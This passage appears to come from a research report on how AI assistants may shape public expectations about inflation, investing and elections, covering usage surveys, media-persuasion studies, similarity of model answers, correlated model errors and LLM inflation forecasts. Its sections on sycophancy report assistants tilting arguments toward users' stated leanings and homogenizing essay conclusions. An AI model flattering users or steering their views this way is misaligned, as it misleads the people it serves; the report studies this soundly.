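| The Fed's full statement after a meeting | −1.19 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| A *USA Today* article on the same meeting | −0.44 | −0.12 | +0.09 |
| The recent rise in petrol prices | +1.48 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
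| The unemployment rate | −0.33 | −0.29 | −0.13 |
| US population growth (2% over three years) | −0.22 | −0.10 | +0.03 |

People who expected 2.5% could lower their forecasts by a whole point after reading a figure of about 2% because the researchers changed the question. They first asked for probabilities and then for a single best guess, and the second question produced higher answers even in the group that read nothing. The researchers used the population figure as a placebo to check whether people would move towards any 2% they saw, and found that they did so only slightly.

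Reading a single number moved people's expectations about as much as reading the Fed's full statement, and it also brought those expectations closer together. Allowing for the change of question, those who read the Fed's forecast gave it a weight of roughly 70%, far above the 25% in the earlier example of an assistant that moved the national average by 0.1 point. But the convergence did not last. Three months later, people's original views predicted their answers at least as well in that group as in the group that read nothing. The researchers also asked people who had read the Fed's target what that target was, and most of the effect on their answers was gone within six months. Coibion and colleagues conclude that a central bank must repeat its message to influence households.

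The newspaper article moved expectations less than half as far as the Fed's statement did, although it was shorter and easier to read. Coibion and colleagues think people discounted it because it came from a newspaper. In a later survey, respondents rated newspapers as less credible than television, the government, friends or social media. But newspapers scored only 0.23 points below the government on a five-point scale, which seems a small gap for such a large difference in effect. The article's wording may also have mattered. People surveyed in June read an article that opened with inflation "creeping higher" and lowered their expectations by 0.33 points. Those surveyed in May read an earlier, more upbeat article and lowered theirs by 0.58 points, though the difference could be due to chance.

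Changes in expectations also affected spending. People whose inflation expectations rose because of what they had read spent more each month over the next six months, but bought fewer cars, houses and other expensive items.

### Cable news and votes

The best-known study of slanted news, *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007), compared voting in 9,256 towns with and without Fox News, a conservative cable channel launched in October 1996. By November 2000, local cable companies had added the channel in about 20% of American towns. The timing depended largely on their separate contracts, so neighbouring towns often differed for reasons unrelated to politics. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that got Fox News than in similar towns that didn't. Voting in the two sets of towns had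 not been diverging before the channel existed.

Fox News reached about 35% of households by the 2000 election, so the national effect was 0.15 to 0.2 points, or some 200,000 votes. DellaVigna and Kaplan think this probably decided the extremely close election, though it was small beside the overall swing of 3.5 points in their sample. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels. Republicans also gained 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which Fox News had not covered directly, so the channel seems to have shifted general political views as well as opinions of particular candidates.

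Estimates of Fox News's persuasiveness depend on how its viewers are counted. About 17% of Americans said they had watched the channel in the past week, but only 3.5% of people in a smaller sample recorded at least half an hour of viewing in a diary. The channel persuaded an estimated 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican by the broader measure, and 11% to 28% by the narrower one, which attributes the same votes to fewer viewers. Estimates for AI assistants will face the same problem, because someone who has asked an assistant one question about an election and someone who asks every day both count as users.

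Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used accidental differences in Fox News's channel number between places to estimate its effect on voting. People watch a channel more if its number is low. Where Fox News's position led people to watch 2.5 more minutes a week, the Republican vote share was 0.3 percentage points higher. They also modelled viewers who choose news that suits their politics and whose politics then shift towards what they watch. In that model, removing Fox News would have cut the Republican vote share by 0.46 points in 2000 and 6.34 points in 2008. The effect increased as the channel's audience grew and its slant became more conservative. The 2008 figure depends much more on the model's assumptions than the estimate from channel positions does.

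Both studies measure votes rather than expectations about the economy or who will win. But they show that a shared source can make its audience more alike while moving that audience away from everyone else.

### Same statistics, different expectations

Democrats and Republicans have access to the same official statistics and polls, yet they keep expecting different things. For example, each party expected to win the Senate in 2026. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber studied the same division in a survey shortly before the 2020 presidential election, *Political Polarization and Expected Economic Outcomes* (2020). Most respondents in each party were very confident that their own candidate, Biden or Trump, would win. Both sides predicted a fairly healthy economy if their candidate won and a dire one if he lost. Since most people expected their candidate to win, the two sides' overall economic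 forecasts were similar.

The two sides disagreed about who would win and what each result would bring, but an ordinary survey question about the economy would have recorded little disagreement. After the election, one side would have to revise its forecast sharply. When the researchers showed people recent polls, most changed their views little unless they were independents or had already been unsure.

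Partisans seem to resist simple facts about inflation less. In the 2018 experiment, reading the Fed's forecast lowered Democrats' expectations by 1.64 points and Republicans' by 0.75. But Democrats also lowered theirs by 0.65 points after reading an irrelevant population figure, while Republicans barely changed theirs. Subtracting that response leaves a drop of about 1.0 point for Democrats and 0.7 for Republicans, a difference small enough to be chance. A shared source may therefore bring partisans closer on a number such as next year's inflation without narrowing their disagreement about how an election will affect the economy.

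### What changes when people ask an assistant

If Chahrour and colleagues are right, a headline about inflation is alarming partly because it shows that an editor thought the subject important. An assistant's answer doesn't show this when the user raised the subject, so it might cause less alarm than a news story with the same facts, and good news might have more effect than it does in a newspaper. Being able to ask again could also offset the forgetting in the 2018 experiment. However, people have to want to ask, and households' behaviour between 2000 and 2014 suggests that many won't when inflation is low.

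Readers of a newspaper all got the same text, which researchers could later search for the word "recession". An assistant adapts its answer to the conversation and may lean towards what the user already believes, so two people who say they asked ChatGPT about inflation may have read quite different things. Researchers will find it harder to measure the tone of millions of private answers than that of 30 newspapers, and users will find it harder to notice a slant when they don't see anyone else's answer.

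There are also far fewer assistants than newspapers. The 30 newspapers Doms and Morin studied made up only about two-thirds of the circulation of the 50 largest. If competition weakens a slanted source's influence, as it seems to have done in towns with more cable channels, a bias in one widely used assistant could matter more than a bias in one newspaper. But newspapers were not fully independent of one another. Doms and Morin noticed the same Associated Press stories in several papers on the same day, and an assistant that searches the web may draw on those agency reports too.

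Any source's influence depends on how much people trust it. In the 2018 experiment, people gave roughly 70% weight to the Fed's forecast and 55% to the newspaper article. Experiments with AI conversations about inflation have begun to measure how much weight people give an assistant. Whatever that weight is, users will still see prices in the shops and have party loyalties when they ask about an election.

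## How many people ask AI assistants about the economy, investing and elections?

An assistant can change the average expectation only through people who get its answers on the subject. The earlier example assumed that 40% of the population get them. Companies publish much larger user totals, which count everyone who uses an assistant for any purpose.

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News, and 1.2 billion by 2 November, according to an OpenAI product lead cited by the analyst site Sacra. Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Adding the ChatGPT and Gemini totals would count many people twice, and monthly totals include occasional users whom weekly totals miss.

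American surveys give a better idea of how many people look things up with chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. Around four in ten used them to search for information, but only 13% used them to get news.

The Census Bureau instead asked adults about AI use in their households. It collected the data in June 2025 and published the results in April 2026, and USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports them. Of the adults surveyed, 57% said someone in their household had used AI in the past two months, and 35.1% said someone had used it to find information. Adults could answer yes because of another household member's use, so these figures probably overstate how many adults used AI themselves at the time.

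Few people outside the United States used AI for news either. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Across these countries, 24% of people used AI for information in a given week and 6% used it for news. Both shares had at least doubled in a year.

Users are younger and richer than non-users. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. In the Census data, household AI use was 40.2% among those with incomes under $25,000 and 76.7% among those with $150,000 or more. If assistants are changing expectations, the change should appear first among younger and richer people.

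### Questions about candidates and political news

Pollsters have asked about elections more directly than about prices or shares, but their results vary with the wording. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted in September, shortly before the midterms, by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. It found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, but only 10% had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for.

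*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reported in May that 15% of registered voters were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. *Views on AI in elections* (Verasight, 2026) gives a much higher figure for politics in general. *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* (Pew Research Center) shows that the share who get news this way depends heavily on whether people who rarely do so are counted.

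| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | Getting news from chatbots often or sometimes | 9% |
| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | Getting news from chatbots at least rarely | 25% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Using chatbots to get news | 13% |
| Verasight, March 2026 | Using chatbots to inform themselves about politics | 44% |
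| caucusai, May 2026 | Being likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
| Labow, September 2026 | Having used, or planning to use, AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |

The 44% is hard to believe. Only about half of adults used chatbots in February, so nearly all of those users would have to be using them for politics. Verasight's question began "When using AI chatbots to inform yourself about politics" and asked for a reason, with "I never use chatbots" for this purpose as one of the options. That wording may have led people who had done this once or never to give a reason anyway.

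The AP-NORC poll is the best guide to how many people ask AI assistants about elections, because it used a randomly recruited panel and took place about six weeks before the vote. But its 21% figure includes people who only planned to ask. It also refers to "AI", which some respondents may have taken to include summaries in search results.

Undecided voters may be the easiest for an assistant to sway, but they are less likely to ask one. In the caucusai survey, 9% of those undecided between the parties expected to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters. Undecided voters were also less likely to expect to use each of the other sources in the survey. Among all registered voters, 68% expected to use news articles and 62% to talk to friends, family or colleagues. Chatbot use may grow quickly, though. According to caucusai, the share of voters who looked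 for political information online rose from 4% in 1996 to 29% in 2004.

### Why surveys and conversation logs differ

Political use looks much rarer in logs of real conversations. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify 4.3 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. The definition of political content was broad, covering court rulings, benefits and official forms as well as campaigns. In a check of 3,000 messages, human coders rejected 23% of those the main model had labelled political.

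About three-quarters of the conversations come from WildChat, a collection of chats from people who used public ChatGPT services and agreed to have their messages released. Political content appeared in 3.3% of these, and 4.8% of the political ones were about elections and voting. That means about 0.16% of the conversations, or one in 630, were about elections and voting.

A rate of 1 election conversation in 630 is compatible with a survey figure of 21%, because the first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of people. Suppose someone has 300 conversations a year and each has a 1-in-630 chance of being about an election. The chance that at least one is about an election is 1 − (629/630)^300, or about 38%. A survey asking whether people had ever done this would count anyone who had done it even once. A few enthusiasts probably account for many of the election conversations,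 so the actual share of users who ever have one would be lower than 38%.

Both methods have other weaknesses. Survey respondents can forget what they did, or fail to notice that an answer came from AI. Logs record what users typed, but the conversations aren't a representative sample. Political content appeared in 18.7% of the conversations that users chose to share through public links, more than five times the WildChat rate. People presumably share the conversations they find interesting and leave out routine ones, such as requests for help with a spreadsheet.

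Across the three collections of chat logs Zu studied, users sought information or an explanation in 64.7% of political messages and expressed an opinion or argued in 9.4%. In WildChat, users stated an explicit view in only 8.2% of political conversations. This limits the scope for sycophancy because an assistant usually has no stated opinion to agree with, although it may still infer the user's politics from how they phrase a question.

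### How far people trust the answers

Stated trust in AI is low, but it varies with the question asked. USAFacts reports that only 13.8% of people in households that use AI trusted the information it gave. The Reuters Institute found that 29% of people across the six countries it surveyed trusted ChatGPT and 18% trusted Gemini, though many of the rest had barely used the product and had no view of it. Among people who had seen AI answers in search results, 50% trusted them.

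In the caucusai survey, 14% of voters said AI tools gave more accurate information about candidates than the candidates themselves did, while 36% said the candidates were more accurate. Another 14% rated them equally accurate, and 36% thought neither was accurate.

None of these figures measures w, the weight people give an assistant's forecast when they revise their own. The Census figures show that people use sources they don't say they trust. In the 2018 inflation experiment, stated trust also poorly predicted the newspaper article's effect. People's behavior after reading an answer may be more informative. The Reuters Institute found that among people who saw AI search answers, a third consistently clicked through to the sources, while 28% rarely or never did. Many said they checked answers about health and politics against other sources.

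### A few suppliers, and AI summaries in search engines

Two companies dominate the use of AI assistants, so widespread use could create more shared errors than if people spread their questions over many unrelated assistants. Rijo cites figures from the measurement company Comscore on prompts to seven assistants in the United States. Between January and June 2026, ChatGPT's share fell from 70% to 50% and Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Keys (2026), in *Comscore*, attributes ChatGPT's loss to consumers trying and adopting competing products. Comscore did not publish its panel sizes or margins of error.

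The chance that two randomly chosen prompts went to the same assistant is the sum of the assistants' squared shares. For June, ChatGPT and Gemini contribute 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34, and the other five add between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on how they split the remaining 20%. The chance fell from slightly over one half in January to slightly over one third in June. That is a large drop in concentration, but switching from ChatGPT to Gemini may not make people's errors much more independent, because the errors of different companies' models can be closely correlated, as they were in Spiro's test.

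OpenAI's figures suggest a larger lead. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI claimed that people spent four times as long on ChatGPT as on the next largest AI app, and four times as long as on all other AI apps combined. Both claims can be true only if the second app accounts for nearly all the time spent on ChatGPT's rivals, which is hard to reconcile with Comscore's data. Time and prompts are different measures, but OpenAI also has an interest in appearing dominant.

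Google's share of prompts understates its reach because the company also puts AI summaries, called AI Overviews, above ordinary search results. AI Overviews have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to company figures in PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, has passed one billion. Alphabet's chief executive said in October that the number of search queries was rising at its fastest annual rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

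People who have never opened an AI assistant may still read a language model's answers several times a week in search summaries. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten American adults read AI search summaries, more than the share who used chatbots, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. Search and chatbots are also becoming harder to tell apart. Southern (2026), in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*, describes a usage report that dropped its comparison of AI with search engines because the two could no longer be compared reliably.

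### A rough estimate of exposure

The table shows the estimated share of American adults who get at least one AI answer on each subject over a year. For elections, the range for asking an assistant is 10% to 21%. The lower figure is the share who had used or planned to use AI to decide their vote, and the higher is the share who had done so or planned to do so to learn about a candidate or issue. The search estimate starts from the 62% of voters in the caucusai survey who expected to use Google to learn about candidates. If 60% of them read AI summaries, the upper figure is 37%. The lower figure assumes that only half of these people ever see a summary on the subject, because it is unclear how often Google shows one for a political search.

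The other two rows depend much more on guesswork, because the national figures above do not separate questions about prices or shares from other requests for information. The estimates are therefore based on the assumption that between a quarter and a half of people who use chatbots for information ask about the economy at some point in the year, and between a tenth and a third ask about investing. The table applies the same fractions to people who read search summaries. The section on inflation discusses Gorodnichenko and Heil's survey of households' use of AI.

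| Subject | Ask an assistant | Read a search summary on the subject | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 10–21% | 62% × 60% × (½ to 1) = 19–37% | 19–50% |
| The economy, including prices | 40% × (¼ to ½) = 10–20% | 60% × (¼ to ½) = 15–30% | 15–44% |
| Investing | 40% × (⅒ to ⅓) = 4–13% | 60% × (⅒ to ⅓) = 6–20% | 6–31% |

The low end of the last column assumes that everyone who asks an assistant also reads the summaries, or the reverse, so it equals the larger of the two shares. The high end assumes that the two habits are unrelated, which for elections gives 1 − (0.79 × 0.63), or about 50%. People who like AI probably do both, so the true figure is likely below the high end. The share of adults who get news from chatbots, 13%, falls within the range for asking about the economy, which slightly supports that estimate.

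For inflation, these shares suggest a small effect on the national average. If 10% to 20% of people ask an assistant and move their forecasts a quarter of the way to its figure, and that figure is wrong by one percentage point, the average moves by 0.025 to 0.05 points, too little to detect reliably in the published medians. Including search summaries could raise this to about 0.1 points, or about 0.3 points if people gave AI answers the 70% weight that respondents gave the Fed's forecast in 2018. Even that last estimate is on the high side, because many questions about the economy don't produce an inflation forecast, and people who ask in March may have forgotten the answer by September.

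A much smaller shift can decide a close election. If 10% of voters use AI to decide how to vote and it persuades one in twenty of them to switch to the same party, that party's share of the vote rises by half a percentage point. Fox News added about as much to the Republican share in the towns it reached by 2000.

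## Do different users and different assistants get the same answers?

The exposure estimates assumed that everyone who asks an assistant gets the same figure. But two people who ask ChatGPT about inflation may get different answers, and someone who asks Gemini may get another. The more these answers differ, the less error the users share.

### What pushes answers together or apart

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they pick up many of the same facts, phrases and popular mistakes. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review of the research, argues that predicting the next word also favours what is most typical in that text.

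Tuning a model after its initial training can narrow the range further. Suppose that before tuning, a model answers a question about next year's inflation with 2.5%, 3% or 4%, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. Two users would get the same figure 34% of the time. If raters prefer the middle answer, and tuning raises its probability to 90% and leaves 5% for each of the others, two users would get the same figure about 82% of the time. In its literature summary, *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that researchers have most consistently identified tuning as the main cause of repetitive output. The summary also cites evidence that models' answers vary less than the results of simple web searches. Someone who asks a chatbot instead of searching may therefore see a narrower range of views.

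Assistants that search the web can also find the same pages. Two of them might quote the same New York Fed release even if their models would have given different figures without it.

Randomness in an assistant's word choice, sycophancy and differences in how people phrase their questions all make answers differ. Many assistants also draw on a user's earlier conversations, so a baker may get an answer about flour prices and a tenant one about rents. The table shows what probably happens to each influence when a user switches to another company's assistant.

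| Influence | Effect on answers | After switching assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping training text | Together | Mostly remains |
| Similar tuning | Together | Weakens somewhat, because each company tunes its own model |
| Same web pages | Together | Remains if both assistants find those pages |
| Quirks of one model | Together, among its users | Disappears, but the new model has its own quirks |
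| Random choice of words | Apart | Remains |
| Wording of the question | Apart | Remains |
| Memory of the user | Apart | Disappears until the new assistant learns about the user |
| Sycophancy | Apart | Remains if the user reveals the same views |

Switching therefore protects people mainly from errors that belong to one company's model.

### How similar are the answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how much answers vary. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real ChatGPT conversations, such as one for a motto for a social media page. They sampled 50 answers to each request from each model, with settings that allow a good deal of randomness.

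To compare the answers, they used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers representing its meaning. The similarity of two texts with lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Lists that point in the same direction score 1. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Jiang and colleagues found that when one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two versions of the Qwen model produced the same motto word for word. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. With a sampling method intended to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. The researchers could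 not establish the cause, but they suggest that the models may share data or have learned from one another's output.

In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed just two main clusters, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing time as a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that this description was wrong and that the similarity scores exaggerated the effect. They repeated the metaphor test with 15 mostly newer models and 12 topics. Every clustering method found more than two clusters, and one found between 22 and 41 for each topic. Time was also among the least varied topics, so it was a favourable example for the original claim.

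Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object to the comparison with unrelated requests. Any two sensible answers to the same request will share a subject, some vocabulary and probably a format, so they will score well above 0.2 whether or not they express the same idea. A fairer comparison uses answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas, 20% or 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The 61.2% in the original test is still two to three times as high, so some of the effect remains.

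The original study also didn't measure how similar people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and human writers might often make the same comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some human answers but dropped them because they suspected that most had come from language models.

They still found that answers were highly concentrated. The river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 metaphors about time and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original study. This concentration matters more for people's expectations than the number of clusters does. If an assistant told four out of five users that inflation would be about 3% and gave the rest many different figures, most people would still hear the same forecast.

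Rewording the request made the answers somewhat more varied. Asking the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled one measure of variety across their answers. The most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. These rewordings also asked for originality, and few people want originality in an inflation forecast. Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary paraphrases of a request could still lead to answers that shared whole phrases.

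Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, supplied the missing human comparison. They used 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, each with about three answers from different volunteers, and generated 50 answers to each prompt from each of 23 models. The average similarities were:

| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
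| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Changing models closes slightly more than half of the gap in variety between one model's answers and those of a group of people ((0.857 − 0.750)/(0.857 − 0.657) = 0.535). On this measure, a public that uses several assistants gets more varied answers than one that relies on a single assistant, but less varied answers than people would give one another.

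In every language, one model's answers were more alike than those of several people. This gap persisted with two other embedding models and with a measure that counts shared four-character strings. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', but cutting all of them to 500 characters made little difference to the string measure. The comparison between different models and people is less certain, because Davey and colleagues made it with only one embedding model. The result also reversed in Basque, where people's answers were more alike than the models'.

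The study tested 23 models, all of which anyone can download, so it did not cover ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Models that were better at translating into a language also tended to give less varied answers in it. This gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve, though it doesn't prove that better models become more repetitive.

### When models are wrong together

Similarity scores don't show whether two answers contain the same forecast. "Inflation will be 2% next year" and "Inflation will be 6% next year" share nearly all their words, while two very different essays may both contain a forecast of 3%. Agreement is harmless, and even useful, when the answer is right. The accuracy of a crowd's expectations depends most on whether models make the same mistakes.

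*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' mistakes on multiple-choice questions. The data came from two public collections of test results, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, run by Stanford. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
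|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer only slightly more often than comparable models from different companies. The difference was 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

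More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This may matter less over time for exam questions, because better models make fewer mistakes on them. But inflation and election results are partly unpredictable, so even an excellent model will often get them wrong.

Asking several models doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models made their errors independently and each was right only 75% of the time, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

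Random guessing is an undemanding comparison here too. A tricky exam question often has one tempting wrong answer, and people would fall for it as well. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two collections while allowing for the difficulty of each question. They used a standard formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct response = Φ(a × ability + d)

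The formula gives each model an ability level. For each question, d measures how easy it is, and a measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the result into a probability. Once the formula accounted for difficulty, most of the unexplained agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every model gets wrong because of a shared flaw simply looks hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the errors seemed unrelated, but the correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models for comparison. They conclude that they cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

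The shared error affects people's average expectation under either explanation, but the explanation matters for deciding whether assistants caused it. If a question is hard for everyone, people would probably have made the same mistake without an assistant. If it is hard only for language models, relying on them introduces a new error.

Suppose half of all users ask one assistant, half ask another, and each assistant's inflation forecast is typically wrong by one percentage point. If the two assistants' errors are independent, the average of their forecasts is typically wrong by about 0.71 points, 29% less than if everyone used one assistant. If the errors have a correlation of 0.77, as the models' errors did on Spiro's yes-or-no questions, the average is typically wrong by 0.94 points, only 6% less.

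Spiro's three models also all overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. For economic questions the average overestimate was 8 points, though there were only 31 of them. Some of this could be because the forecasts stayed close to 50%, which would be too high on average if most of the events did not happen. Even so, a user who switched among these models would not have avoided the bias. The section on households covers models' forecasts of inflation.

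### Sycophancy and personalization

In the earlier example with five people, the flattering assistant drove them further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether this happens in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). Of the 249 researchers they asked to predict the result, 82% expected AI advice to push people apart.

The experiment had 1,510 American participants and 30 tasks. One asked for a forecast of the American stock market over three years. Another asked people to rate a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Each participant did ten randomly chosen tasks as follows:

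1. They read the task and said which way they were leaning.
2. They then had no chat, a chat with an ordinary assistant, or a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic. The choice was random for each task.
3. Those with an assistant chatted for up to four minutes. The suggested opening message told it which way they leaned.
4. They made their final decision.

The ordinary assistant was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. There was at least weak statistical evidence that the two groups moved closer in ten of the 30 tasks, and apart in only one.

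Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the information in the answers. Even a flattering assistant's answers include facts and counterarguments the user had not considered, and users seem to allow for its bias. The two groups converged more when the answers contained more opposing arguments and more objective facts. On tasks with a correct answer, advice also made people slightly more accurate.

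The two groups converged less when they used the more sycophantic assistant, which was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user. But they did not end up significantly further apart than people who had no chat. So ordinary levels of sycophancy do preserve some differences, but the information in the answers more than offset this effect.

Switching assistants would probably make little difference. The researchers sent the suggested opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and the average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary assistant. They found no upward trend in sycophancy over time. Participants rated the more sycophantic version as less useful, so companies have little reason to increase flattery.

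This is strong evidence against the idea that AI advice usually drives people apart, but the experiment measured the gap between two groups rather than the full spread of individual answers. It also emphasized users' views more than real political chats do, since people seldom state their views in them. On the other hand, each chat lasted only a few minutes, and an assistant that someone has used for a year could tailor its answers without the person restating their opinion.

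An assistant can personalize its answers without flattering users. Two people with different jobs and debts may need different financial advice, and an assistant that accounts for those differences will reduce homogenization without misleading either of them. But if it adapts only the examples and not the underlying forecast, users may see very different answers and still share an error. The section on investors covers how much financial advice varies in practice.

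### Do users start to write and think alike?

Similar answers matter only if people absorb them. Most of the evidence concerns writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people who used a language model produced essays, stories or ideas that were more alike. In one experiment, the stories were individually better but still more alike. The paper also describes an analysis of 880,000 texts that found more uniform writing but no change in core content.

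Detectable changes in writing style may reveal little about opinions. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), for example, found fainter traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts written since language models became common. The traces faded further when the researchers had a model rewrite every abstract, though few authors use the tools so heavily. Many other studies don't examine assisted writers. Most compare text that a model wrote alone with text that people wrote alone, according to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026).

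Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested whether using an assistant changes what people argue. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly allowed 55 of them to use an assistant. The essays of those who relied on it heavily were similar to each other and different from those of people who had no assistant. The share of essays that took a neutral position was also 69% higher among these heavy users. They said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the other writers were with theirs.

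People who used the assistant only a little, for information or advice, wrote essays as varied as those of people without one. This comparison needs some caution because participants chose how heavily to use the assistant, and those with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write the essay. A neutral essay also doesn't prove that the participant's opinion became neutral.

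A second test removed the effect of people's choices. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, and had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise them using an expert's comments. The students' own revisions had been small and gone in different directions. All three companies' models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, and sometimes altered the conclusion even when told to correct only the grammar. Switching companies would again have offered little protection.

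Someone who asks an assistant about inflation is more like a person who looks up information for an essay than one who has the essay written for them. They can compare the answer with prices they have seen and keep much of their own view. But a number is much easier to adopt than an argument, so the variety among essay writers who only look up information may not carry over to inflation forecasts.

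Assisted writing can also affect later answers, because companies may train new models on it. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) describes this loop mathematically. If writers keep adapting to one shared model that is trained on their writing, variety can fall to a low level. Personalized models and writers' own preferences can preserve variety. The theory concerns style, but a popular forecast could circulate in the same way if people repeat it online and later models are trained on those pages.

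Direct evidence on opinions is much scarcer. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), participants prepared for a group discussion of policy by reflecting with an AI guide or without one. Discussion narrowed the range of opinions in every condition, and narrowed it most among those who had used the guide. Yet their opinions shifted by 0.73 points overall on a seven-point scale, no more than in the other conditions (0.76 and 0.79). The AI guide may have made people more open to one another's arguments without giving them all the same opinion. People who ask an assistant about prices or candidates usually do so alone, with no discussion afterwards.

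## Do AI assistants change what households expect about inflation?

Economists have tested language models' inflation forecasts more thoroughly than they have tested how those forecasts affect readers. The forecasts are still a useful starting point because they show which errors households could pick up from an assistant.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

*Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (Faria e Castro and Leibovici, 2024) tested how well PaLM, a Google model that preceded Gemini, forecast American inflation between 2019 and 2023. PaLM's errors were smaller than those of the professional forecasters surveyed by the Philadelphia Fed in most years and at almost every horizon. But the researchers generated the forecasts after the event, when PaLM's training data could have included the actual inflation figures.

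*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a San Francisco Fed working paper, tested GPT-4 Turbo, a now-old OpenAI model, in real time. Every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, the researchers asked it to estimate inflation for the current month and each of the next 12. The model had no web access, and the official figures did not yet exist. In October 2025 the researchers reproduced the usual backtest by sending the same request with pretend dates from January 2019 to April 2024 and telling the model to use nothing it would not have known on the date given.

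They compared the estimates for the current month with the Cleveland Fed's nowcasts, daily estimates of inflation made before the official figure comes out. In the table, the typical error is the square root of the average squared error, in percentage points. "Wrong direction" is the share of months in which the estimate rose when inflation fell, or fell when inflation rose.

| Period | Kind of test | Typical error, GPT-4 Turbo | Typical error, Cleveland Fed | Wrong direction, GPT-4 Turbo | Wrong direction, Cleveland Fed |
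|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023 | Backtest | 0.47 | 0.31 | 24% | 18% |
| May 2023 to April 2024 | Backtest | 0.48 | 0.13 | 67% | 8% |
| May 2024 to June 2025 | Real time | 0.28 | 0.10 | 54% | 15% |

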